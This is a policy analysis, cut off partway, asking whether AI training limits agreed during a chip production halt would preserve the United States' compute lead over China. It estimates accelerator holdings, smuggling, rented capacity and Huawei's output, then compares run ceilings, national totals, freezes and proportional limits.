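# Would training limits agreed during a chip shortage preserve the leading state's compute advantage?

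## The argument and the terms it depends on

A training limit is an agreed cap on the computing used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments could use one to slow the development of the most capable systems. Computing is a natural target because it depends on specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the advanced ones. If a war or blockade stopped that company's production, no state could add many chips to those it already had, and a limit might be easier to accept.

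One objection to this hope is that a limit agreed during a shortage would fix each state's chip holdings where they stood. The state with the most chips would keep its advantage, so states with fewer would refuse the limit, much as some states refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members.

### Accelerators, FLOP and the installed base

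An accelerator is a chip built for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips. One arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, is a FLOP (floating-point operation). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. At full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Half as many chips could complete the same run in 200 days, so a state with more accelerators can train bigger models, train the same ones sooner, or train several at once.

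AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022, rather than by counting chips. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the most widely used tally. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of 15 million H100-equivalents, using data that Epoch AI published in January. The unit measures only arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness for running models also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of its recent work, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which computing capacity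 grew 2.6 times.

Training produces a model. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, splits a laboratory's computing among inference for customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so more computing for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a laboratory at full speed puts half its computing into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, leaving 45 percent for customers. Under a limit on training, a laboratory would keep its chips and could use those freed from training for other work.

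A state's installed base is the stock of working accelerators it has at a given moment, and each year's new chips are a flow into that stock. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. Had it always grown 2.5 times a year, 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold would have been sold in the latest twelve months, and another year of that growth would bring the world's total to 2.5 times what it is now (ignoring chips that wear out). So most of the stock is recent, and a state that stopped adding chips for a year while others carried on would fall a long way behind.

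### Two kinds of shortage

In 2026, people in the industry use "chip shortage" to mean that factories are producing more AI computing capacity than ever but customers want still more. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces this shortage to investment decisions made several years ago. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because earlier booms had left them with idle plants. Demand from AI companies then exceeded supply, and more spending could not close the gap quickly because a new fabrication plant (a "fab") takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

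By late 2025 TSMC was running its production lines for the newest accelerators at or above planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand was about three times what the company could make. The other bottleneck is the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, which takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

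Output kept rising through all this. In June, Wei called the year's growth "insane" and said that TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In October, the company reported its sixth record quarterly profit in a row (onvista, *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick*, 2026). On 23 November, TSMC, whose October revenue had risen 59.7 percent, said that its advanced capacity still fell short of demand (NOWnews, *AI市場雜音不斷！台積電信心喊話*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter alone, double the quarter before. The world had a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in total at the start of the year.

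A shortage of this kind gives states more to fight over. CNAS calls the allocation of chips "zero-sum" and cites what Nvidia did in March, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of its H200 to China. Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips, for which American firms had confirmed orders. A state that accepted a limit on its computing during such a shortage would give up its place in the queue for chips to another buyer when that place is unusually valuable. That seems unlikely to help states reach an agreement.

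The argument concerns a production halt, in which almost no new accelerators reach anyone. A conflict over Taiwan could cause one, because so many production steps take place there. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators, but TSMC makes them. No rival has matched the quantity and quality of its manufacturing near the scale of single atoms. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the memory, but they ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. The surrounding industry is also in Taiwan, where the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 supply-chain partners for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform alone.

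TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, where one already produces chips. CNAS put the planned investment there at $165 billion in May, and onvista put it at $265 billion in October. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the American plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference in time, given shortages of labour and water.

Estimates of the dependence vary with what they count. CNAS says that TSMC fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics calculates from 2024 capacity that losing Taiwan's production would cut the supply of cutting-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) by 62 percent. It also modelled several scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, none of which produces a complete halt. A blockade cuts the output of advanced electronics such as smartphones by 60 percent, and a war between the United States and China cuts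 it by 75 percent outside China. Accelerators depend on TSMC more than electronics in general do, so their production would probably fall further. Even so, a full halt is best treated as an extreme case, because Huawei's Ascend chips, about 6 percent of the accelerators sold in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, come from a separate manufacturing chain.

The shortage could last a long time, though. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war is unlikely for now, but that damage to the fabs might be unavoidable in a war even if China aimed its missiles carefully. Replacements would take years to build.

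States could also stop production on purpose. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for a full halt to the production and sale of new accelerators for training clusters. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a halt would be simple because inspectors would have to watch only a few key suppliers. But an agreed halt is itself a kind of limit, and a state with few chips could object to it as it might to a limit on training. The argument is therefore clearest when production stops without an agreement.

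### Why a halt might help, and the objection

How much a state gives up by accepting a limit depends on the no-limit path, meaning how states' relative positions would develop without an agreement. If a state expects its computing to grow two and a half times over the next year, a rule that holds it to its present level takes away all of that growth. If chip production has stopped, the same rule deprives the state of almost no new chips, because it wouldn't have received them anyway. The state still loses something, because a training limit also restricts how it can use the chips it has, but both it and its rival lose less than they would in an ordinary year.

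Gan's model suggests a further reason. In the model, two powers pause, and each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes. Computing keeps growing during the pause, so a power that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years in. Deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring, and in Gan's example that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after month 18.9. These figures assume that computing doubles every six months. With no growth, the catch-up time should stay near 12 months, and this pressure on the pause would disappear. Applying the model to a halt in computing growth is an inference, and the model's inputs are illustrative, but the direction of the effect seems right.

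The objection is consistent with all of this. It concerns which state is ahead when the limits take effect. Nobody seems to have published it as an argument about a chip shortage, but its parts come from debates about pauses, export controls and arms control. Together, they make the following argument.

1. In a production halt, each state's holdings of accelerators stay roughly where they are.
2. A training limit agreed during the halt takes those holdings as its base and keeps them unequal.
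3. Unequal holdings still confer power while the limit is in force.
4. The states behind care enough about this to refuse.

Therefore a training limit agreed during a halt either favours the leading state or does not come about.

The leading state is the one with the largest installed base of AI computing. This is currently the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone there. A state behind is any state with less, which in most of this debate means China. A limit "favours" the leading state only if that state ends up further ahead, or stays ahead for longer, than it would have on the no-limit path. Unequal holdings under a limit do not show that the limit helped the leader, because a halt leaves holdings unequal with or without an agreement.

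Each part of the argument could also be wrong on its own. If the only mistake is the claim that the states behind would refuse, we should expect a lopsided agreement. Negotiations need not lead to either a lopsided agreement or a refusal if negotiators could write a limit without reference to existing holdings.

Advocates of a moratorium readily assert the first premise because it makes their proposal less frightening. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, for example, says that existing stockpiles "do not vanish" and will keep serving current workloads.

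The objection's second premise is that negotiators would choose limits that build today's inequality into the rules. In the debate about pauses, this is one possibility among several. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, lists ways to set such a limit. Negotiators could freeze each company at its present level of capability, or let the laggards catch up with the leader and stop everyone there. They could also cap the number of chips that anyone may hold, or the computing used in any one training run. Some of these options would preserve today's inequality and others would not.

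The argument that unequal chip holdings confer power comes from the debate about export controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* describes, and then questions, the reasoning behind the American controls, which is that delaying China by a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first and give the United States a permanent and decisive advantage. Anthropic, the AI company, argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in those controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. CNAS (2025) expects the nation that leads in deploying computing worldwide to have critical leverage over the rules for its use. All three have an open race in mind. The objection requires the stronger claim that a good part of the advantage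 would survive an agreement that restrains training, which none of them makes.

The last part of the argument is China's refusal. Muhammad Amir, who studies strategic competition, asks in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, and clearly expects that it would not. *alesziegler's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the "tentative thesis" that China is unlikely to accept a subordinate position in AI.

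The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes from arms control, though some people make it hopefully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the treaty as a model for an agreement that would let only compliant states import the best chips. If chip production halted, there would be no new chips to offer them.

Some analysts expect the state that is behind to favour limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, and gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in the institute's journal, say that Beijing strongly prefers international arms control on AI, in part because it intends to cheat. If they are right, China would sign readily and the United States would have reason to refuse.

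## Who holds AI accelerators, and how a production halt would change the shares

The objection's first premise is that each state's holdings of AI chips stay roughly constant during a production halt. China's share of the world's AI computing power today is about 5 percent counting the chips its companies own, about 10 percent counting the chips inside its borders, and perhaps 12 percent counting the chips its companies can use.

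### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI's October 2026 figure of 72 percent for the United States is based on where the chips are located, and combines customs records with domestic production figures. The same estimate gives China about 10 percent, including domestically made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a listing of its research. The American share seems fairly reliable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, puts it at roughly 75 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large computing clusters, also put it at roughly 75 percent and gave China 15 percent. The Chinese share is less certain because outsiders can see only some of the country's data centres. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats the Chinese part of Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound.

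Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing total chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 70 percent, and Google alone owns a quarter. These shares go by owner, not location, so a data centre that Microsoft ran in Malaysia would count as American.

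The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of what China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from the legal supply chain by the end of 2025. About half of that comes from one case, in which the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI raises the total because it guesses that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, then lowers it because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, which leaves about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

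The second estimate is based on China's grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one handles, then adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, gives about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent. If the true figure is 1.6 million, most of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

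The median would be about a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's. Adding that 3 percent to the 5 percent that Chinese companies own legally gives a little over 8 percent, close to the 10 percent in the location estimate, so the two measures disagree less than they seem to.

Neither one shows who uses the chips. Most of the companies that train the most capable models rent their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI, for example, gets most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Chinese companies rent too, often abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Singapore and Malaysia on Nvidia chips that American rules kept them from importing, according to a Financial Times report cited in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

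Rented capacity raises China's share. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was about an eighth of the world total, which Epoch AI then put at 20 million. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, including 1 million rented abroad, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

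Rented chips account for a larger share of China's training capacity than of its total computing, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they made up about a fifth of China's computing in November 2026 but a third of the computing it could use to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

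In a crisis, China could lose this rented capacity even if every chip kept working. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington might have deliberately left cloud access unregulated, partly to keep leverage for later. In November the Commerce Department used some of that leverage when it began to require a licence for supplying advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Some operators that already serve such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it.

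Existing chips can also change hands during a production halt. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which do about as much arithmetic as H100s, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Subtracting the rented million from the Institute for Progress's count leaves China with 3.6 million H100-equivalents of its own. If that count excludes the chips in Hong Kong, letting them in would raise China's holdings by about a sixth.

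So the premise is weakest when shares are measured by use. A training limit based on "what each state can use today" would depend heavily on whether the negotiators measured use before or after Washington cut off the rentals.

### What wear does to the ratio

Ownership and location change more slowly. Leaving aside trade in existing chips, a state's stock shrinks as chips fail and grows as new ones arrive:

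next year's stock = (1 − failure rate) × this year's stock + new chips

In an example based on Epoch AI's location shares, the United States starts with 72 units and China with 10. If each loses 8 percent of its chips a year and no new chips arrive, after three years each has 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 78 percent, of its original stock. The United States then has 56.1 units and China has 7.8, so the ratio is still 7.2 to 1.

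The 8 percent annual loss rate is an assumption, but its size doesn't affect the ratio as long as both states lose chips at the same rate. At 3 percent or 20 percent a year, the ratio would still be 7.2 to 1, though at 20 percent each state would have only about half its chips after three years.

Unequal losses would change the ratio, and China's stock is probably harder to keep running. About a third of it may be smuggled, and the owner of a smuggled Nvidia server presumably can't send it back for repair. It is probably also older on average, because China's holdings have grown more slowly than the world's. If Taiwan stopped producing, spare parts would run short everywhere and operators would have to strip broken servers to repair others, which is easier for a company with hundreds of thousands of similar machines. China could, however, service Huawei's chips at home. If neither side added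 chips, and the United States lost 5 percent of its stock a year while China lost 15 percent, the ratio would be about 10 to 1 after three years.

Even so, wear is slow compared with a change in access. Chinese companies get about a fifth of the computing capacity they use by renting it abroad. Losing all of it would reduce their capacity by more than two and a half years of wear at 8 percent a year would.

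### Whose production would stop

The premise depends much more on whether production would stop for everyone. It largely would for the American designers, which rely on TSMC. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* explains that even the chips made in the United States go to Taiwan for packaging. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that the fabs now under way should raise American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, which would still be only about 10 percent of world output.

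Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says in ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (October 2025) that American and Chinese AI chips come from separate production systems, and that Chinese chips are now designed and made in China, no longer at TSMC. If he is right, a war over Taiwan could stop the American supply without stopping the Chinese supply.

China's supply of AI chips still relied partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI's study of Huawei cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the company's leading chip of 2025, which found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024. Chinese firms had also stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

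Its breakdown of Huawei's output for 2026 makes it possible to estimate how much would survive the loss of foreign parts. The total is about 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents:

- 750,000 chips use slower, non-high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms can make.
- 430,000 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.
- 240,000 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 more use smuggled memory.

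Chinese makers can supply memory for 990,000 chips a year, all versions of the Ascend 950. Each does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the processors and could keep making them if TSMC stopped.

If the 10 units above represent the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that China holds excluding rentals, one unit is about 360,000. This conversion is rough because the two figures come from different counts. Huawei's total output for 2026 is then 2.4 units, of which 1.4 don't need foreign memory. An output of 2 units a year during a halt is therefore plausible, though on the high side if all foreign memory disappears and Chinese factories don't expand.

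| Assumption | United States after three years | China after three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 56.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| China adds 1.4 units a year | 56.1 | 11.7 | 4.8 |
| China adds 2 units a year | 56.1 | 13.3 | 4.2 |

The table assumes losses of 8 percent a year on both sides. In the last two rows, China's stock grows by up to a third while the American stock shrinks, and the American lead falls by a third or more.

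A ratio of 4.2 to 1 in rated arithmetic probably overstates China's position in training, at least for the next few years, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

The result also depends on how complete the halt is. If China adds 2 units a year, the United States must add 14.4, or about 5.2 million H100-equivalents, to keep the ratio at 7.2 to 1. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, so less than a quarter of that would be enough if it all went to American buyers. Production outside China would have to fall by more than about three quarters before the American lead began to shrink. If a blockade cut accelerator output by 60 percent, the figure Bloomberg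 Economics gives for advanced electronics overall, the lead would probably still grow.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which seems to suggest the opposite. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so the figure counts carmakers and phone factories that can't get chips, as well as their customers. The figure measures how much a country's industries depend on a steady supply of chips of all kinds. A few protected factories can keep running while a country loses a great deal of economic output, so the figure doesn't show how many accelerators the country could make in a war.

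Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, published in Insurance Journal (2026), shows a smaller imbalance in the same direction, cutting China's output by 11 percent in the first year and America's by 6.6 percent. Losses of this size would probably affect the accelerator industry indirectly. If imports of ordinary chips stopped, Huawei would have to compete with China's car industry, phone makers and armed forces for SMIC's production lines. The government could put Huawei first, but the others would then get less capacity.

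Chinese factories also depend on foreign equipment. Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker chips by stacking one processor on another, and the machines that bond the layers come mainly from foreign firms. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made 27 percent of its sales to China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. A war would presumably interrupt deliveries and repairs. China might then keep its existing capacity but be unable to expand it, in which case a constant output of 1.4 or 2 units a year is a reasonable guess.

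If the equipment kept arriving, a long halt could erase the American lead. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China produces 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a single year. On the conversion used here, America's 72 units are about 26 million H100-equivalents, and four years of wear without new chips would leave about 19 million. One year of Chinese output on that scale would nearly close the gap. This would require a very long halt, no recovery of production elsewhere, and a Chinese memory industry that meets its most ambitious targets during a war. That seems unlikely, but the possibility makes the premise weaker the longer the halt lasts.

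If states agreed to stop production everywhere, Huawei would have to stop too, and the first row of the table would apply. So the premise is about right for an agreed halt that inspectors can enforce, but wrong for a halt caused by a war over Taiwan if Chinese fabs keep working.

### What would have happened without a limit

A limit that keeps today's ratio of American to Chinese compute favours the United States only if the ratio would otherwise have fallen. The ratio would fall while a war shut off American supply and Chinese factories kept running, but it would probably rise quickly after supply recovered.

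The ratio between two countries' chip stocks moves towards the ratio of the new chips they add. If the United States has 7.2 times as much computing as China, China has to add about 14 percent as much as the United States each year to keep its relative position. Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing as Nvidia in 2026, and the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6 percent. Feith reports a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, that Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing as the United States.

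Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By then Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei about 1 million. The main bottleneck now is memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026. Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but the gap in chip performance will have grown by then. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so TSMC will fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC until at least 2030. Nvidia's best chip is already rated to do about 7 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's, and the difference should reach 17.5 times in 2027.

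The 4 percent and 1 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory and the second excludes them. Counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output rises from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. China's industry is catching up from a very low base while its foreign supplies run out. The difference hardly matters for the ratio of holdings, since both 1 percent and 4 percent are far below 14 percent.

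China could make up some of the difference with imports. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licences for H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the supply to American buyers. The Institute for Progress argues that while manufacturing capacity is short, each H200 exported reduces American computing by more than it adds to China's, because the same capacity could make newer and faster chips. If so, large exports would narrow the gap by reducing American computing as well as increasing China's.

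Exports have been modest so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it was no longer shipping them. Financial Express reports that Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. American permission alone is therefore not enough to narrow the gap.

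Before the November rule on rentals, the Institute for Progress estimated China's total computing from all these channels. It expected the total to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented. China's own holdings would grow from 3.6 million to 6 million, or by a factor of about 1.7. Suppose the American stock grew by a factor of 2.5, the worldwide rate that Epoch AI's sales data imply. In one ordinary year, the United States would then go from 72 to 180 units and China from 10 to about 17, raising the ratio from 7.2 to nearly 11. In that case, a limit that held the ratio at 7.2 would leave China relatively better off than no limit.

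The case that the gap would narrow depends mostly on what happens after 2028. Futurum, a market research firm, predicts in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese memory and processors will stop depending on foreign suppliers around 2027 or 2028. Its main evidence on processors is that Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion. Huawei was using up foreign parts during that period, so the growth is weak evidence of what it can do without them.

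Epoch AI's own figures better support the case that the gap will narrow. They show Huawei's output rising from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Huawei's first AI chips with stacked processors are due in 2030. Chinese laboratories that must use Huawei's Ascend chips will also find faults in the company's software, which should help Huawei fix them.

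None of this gets China to the 14 percent it would need by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it could buy at home that year, a volume Epoch AI calls implausible, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, so it would just about keep pace if Nvidia stopped growing for two years. The American lead would probably be larger in 2030 than it is now, unless Washington allowed far more exports and Beijing accepted them.

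The timing of a limit therefore matters a good deal. Suppose a war lasts three years, China goes on making 2 units of chips a year, and the states agree to a rule that forbids any of them to add to its chips. If they agreed to it on the first day, China would give up 6 units of new chips and the United States almost nothing, and the objection would be correct for those three years. If they agreed to it on the last day, the rule would fix the ratio at 4.2 to 1, the best that China had achieved. Without a limit, China would lose that gain if the United States went back to adding 43 units a year (60 percent of its present stock of 72, the share that would be less than a year old at current growth rates) while China still added 2. The ratio would be 6.6 to 1 after one year and 8.6 to 1 after two.

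## Which kinds of training limit would preserve a lead

The objection's second premise is that a limit agreed during a halt would be based on each state's chips and keep the holdings unequal. Whether it would depends on what the negotiators count and how they set the limit. They could count the FLOP in a single training run, all the training a country does in some period, or the chips it has. They could give every state the same limit or base each state's limit on what it already has. These choices produce four basic kinds of limit, and only two of them hold states at their present ratio.

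### The four limits in one example

Suppose that the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, so the ratio is again 7.2 to 1. These figures are 72 and 10 percent of 20 million, Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in the spring. Suppose also that inspectors can check compliance with whatever the two countries agree to.

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the example assumes that they reach 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days, one chip then performs:

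989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. Without a training limit, the United States could put 4.4 × 10^28 FLOP into one 90-day run and China 6.2 × 10^27, if each country could somehow join all its chips together.

An equal run ceiling sets the same limit for every state on the FLOP used in any single training run. It constrains only developers that would otherwise train something bigger, so it would not affect most countries. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took this form. It capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but set no numerical limit on how many tests each state could conduct.

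With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the largest model each country could train would be the same size. But the American chip stock is enough for about 440 runs at the ceiling at once, and the Chinese stock for about 60. The United States could also finish sooner. If it could join a million chips for one run, it would reach the ceiling in about three days. The ceiling doesn't limit how many chips a country can add, so once production resumes, each country's holdings would depend on the market and export controls. After one year of the ordinary growth assumed earlier, the United States could do about 1,100 runs at once and China about 100, though their largest models would still be the same size.

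An equal national total limits the total amount of training each country can do in a given period. The START I treaty of 1991 took this form, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Suppose that negotiators set the total at 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP every 90 days, which is all that China's 2 million chips can do. The United States could then use only 14 percent of its chips for training and would have to use the rest for something else or leave them idle. The two countries would do equal amounts of training, even after the halt, because new American chips would not raise the American allowance.

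An equal national total is the worst of the four limits for the leading state, but how bad depends on the level. If each country were allowed as much training as 5 million chips can do, China could not fill its allowance and the United States would do 2.5 times as much training. A total above what 14.4 million chips can do would restrict neither country. Wear could also restore some of the lead. If both countries lose 8 percent of their chips a year and add none, after three years China can fill only 78 percent of an allowance that matched its original stock, while the United States can still fill all of it. An equal total also requires each government to divide the allowance among its own companies, which Washington would probably find harder than agreeing to a ceiling on runs.

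A freeze on holdings forbids any state from adding chips to its installed base, regardless of how it uses them. The 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, the first of its kind, froze the number of strategic missile launchers in this way. In the example, the ratio stays at 7.2 to 1 during the halt and afterwards until the freeze ends.

Negotiators would have to decide whether a state may replace chips that wear out. If replacement is allowed and only China has working factories, China keeps its 2 million chips while the American stock falls to 11.2 million over three years, and the ratio of American to Chinese chips drops to 5.6. Negotiators would also have to count computing capacity rather than chips, because otherwise a state could replace each old chip with a new one that is several times as fast.

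A proportional limit gives each state a share of what it already has. The 1922 Washington naval treaty did this when it allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. If each country may use half its chips for training, the United States could train on 7.2 million chips and China on 1 million. The ratio stays at 7.2 to 1 for as long as the agreement lasts if the shares are based on each country's stock at signature. If they are based on current stock instead, the ratio changes with the countries' holdings. It would be nearly 11 to 1 after one year of ordinary growth, and the leading state would have lost none of its relative advantage.

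| Limit | Ratio of largest possible runs | Ratio of total training during the halt | Ratio of total training after one ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Equal run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Equal national total at China's capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freeze of holdings | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Half of the stock held at signature | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese training, excluding the effects of chip wear and Chinese chip production during the halt. The second premise is true of the last two rows. It is false of an equal limit on each state's total training if that limit is low enough for the trailing state to reach. An equal ceiling on each training run leaves the states with unequal numbers of chips, but the ceiling isn't based on those holdings, and the same inequality would exist without an agreement.

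The counts of 440 and 60 runs are upper bounds because they assume that neither country reserves any chips for customers and that each can divide its stock into clusters of 32,500. Chips spread over many sites do not form one cluster, because chips must constantly exchange results during training and links between sites are much slower than links within a building. China probably has more of its chips in small sites, so 60 is likely the more generous estimate.

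Having scattered chips may become less of a disadvantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Their concern is cheating, but a law-abiding state with scattered chips could use the same technique to train up to the ceiling.

The wording of the ceiling also affects the counts. A developer that trains several hundred variants of a model to find the best settings could call them several hundred runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts a large search of this kind as a single run if it changes the models' parameters. Under that definition, the United States would gain less from its extra chips.

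### The MIRI agreement

That draft is the fullest published proposal for a training limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published it in November 2025.

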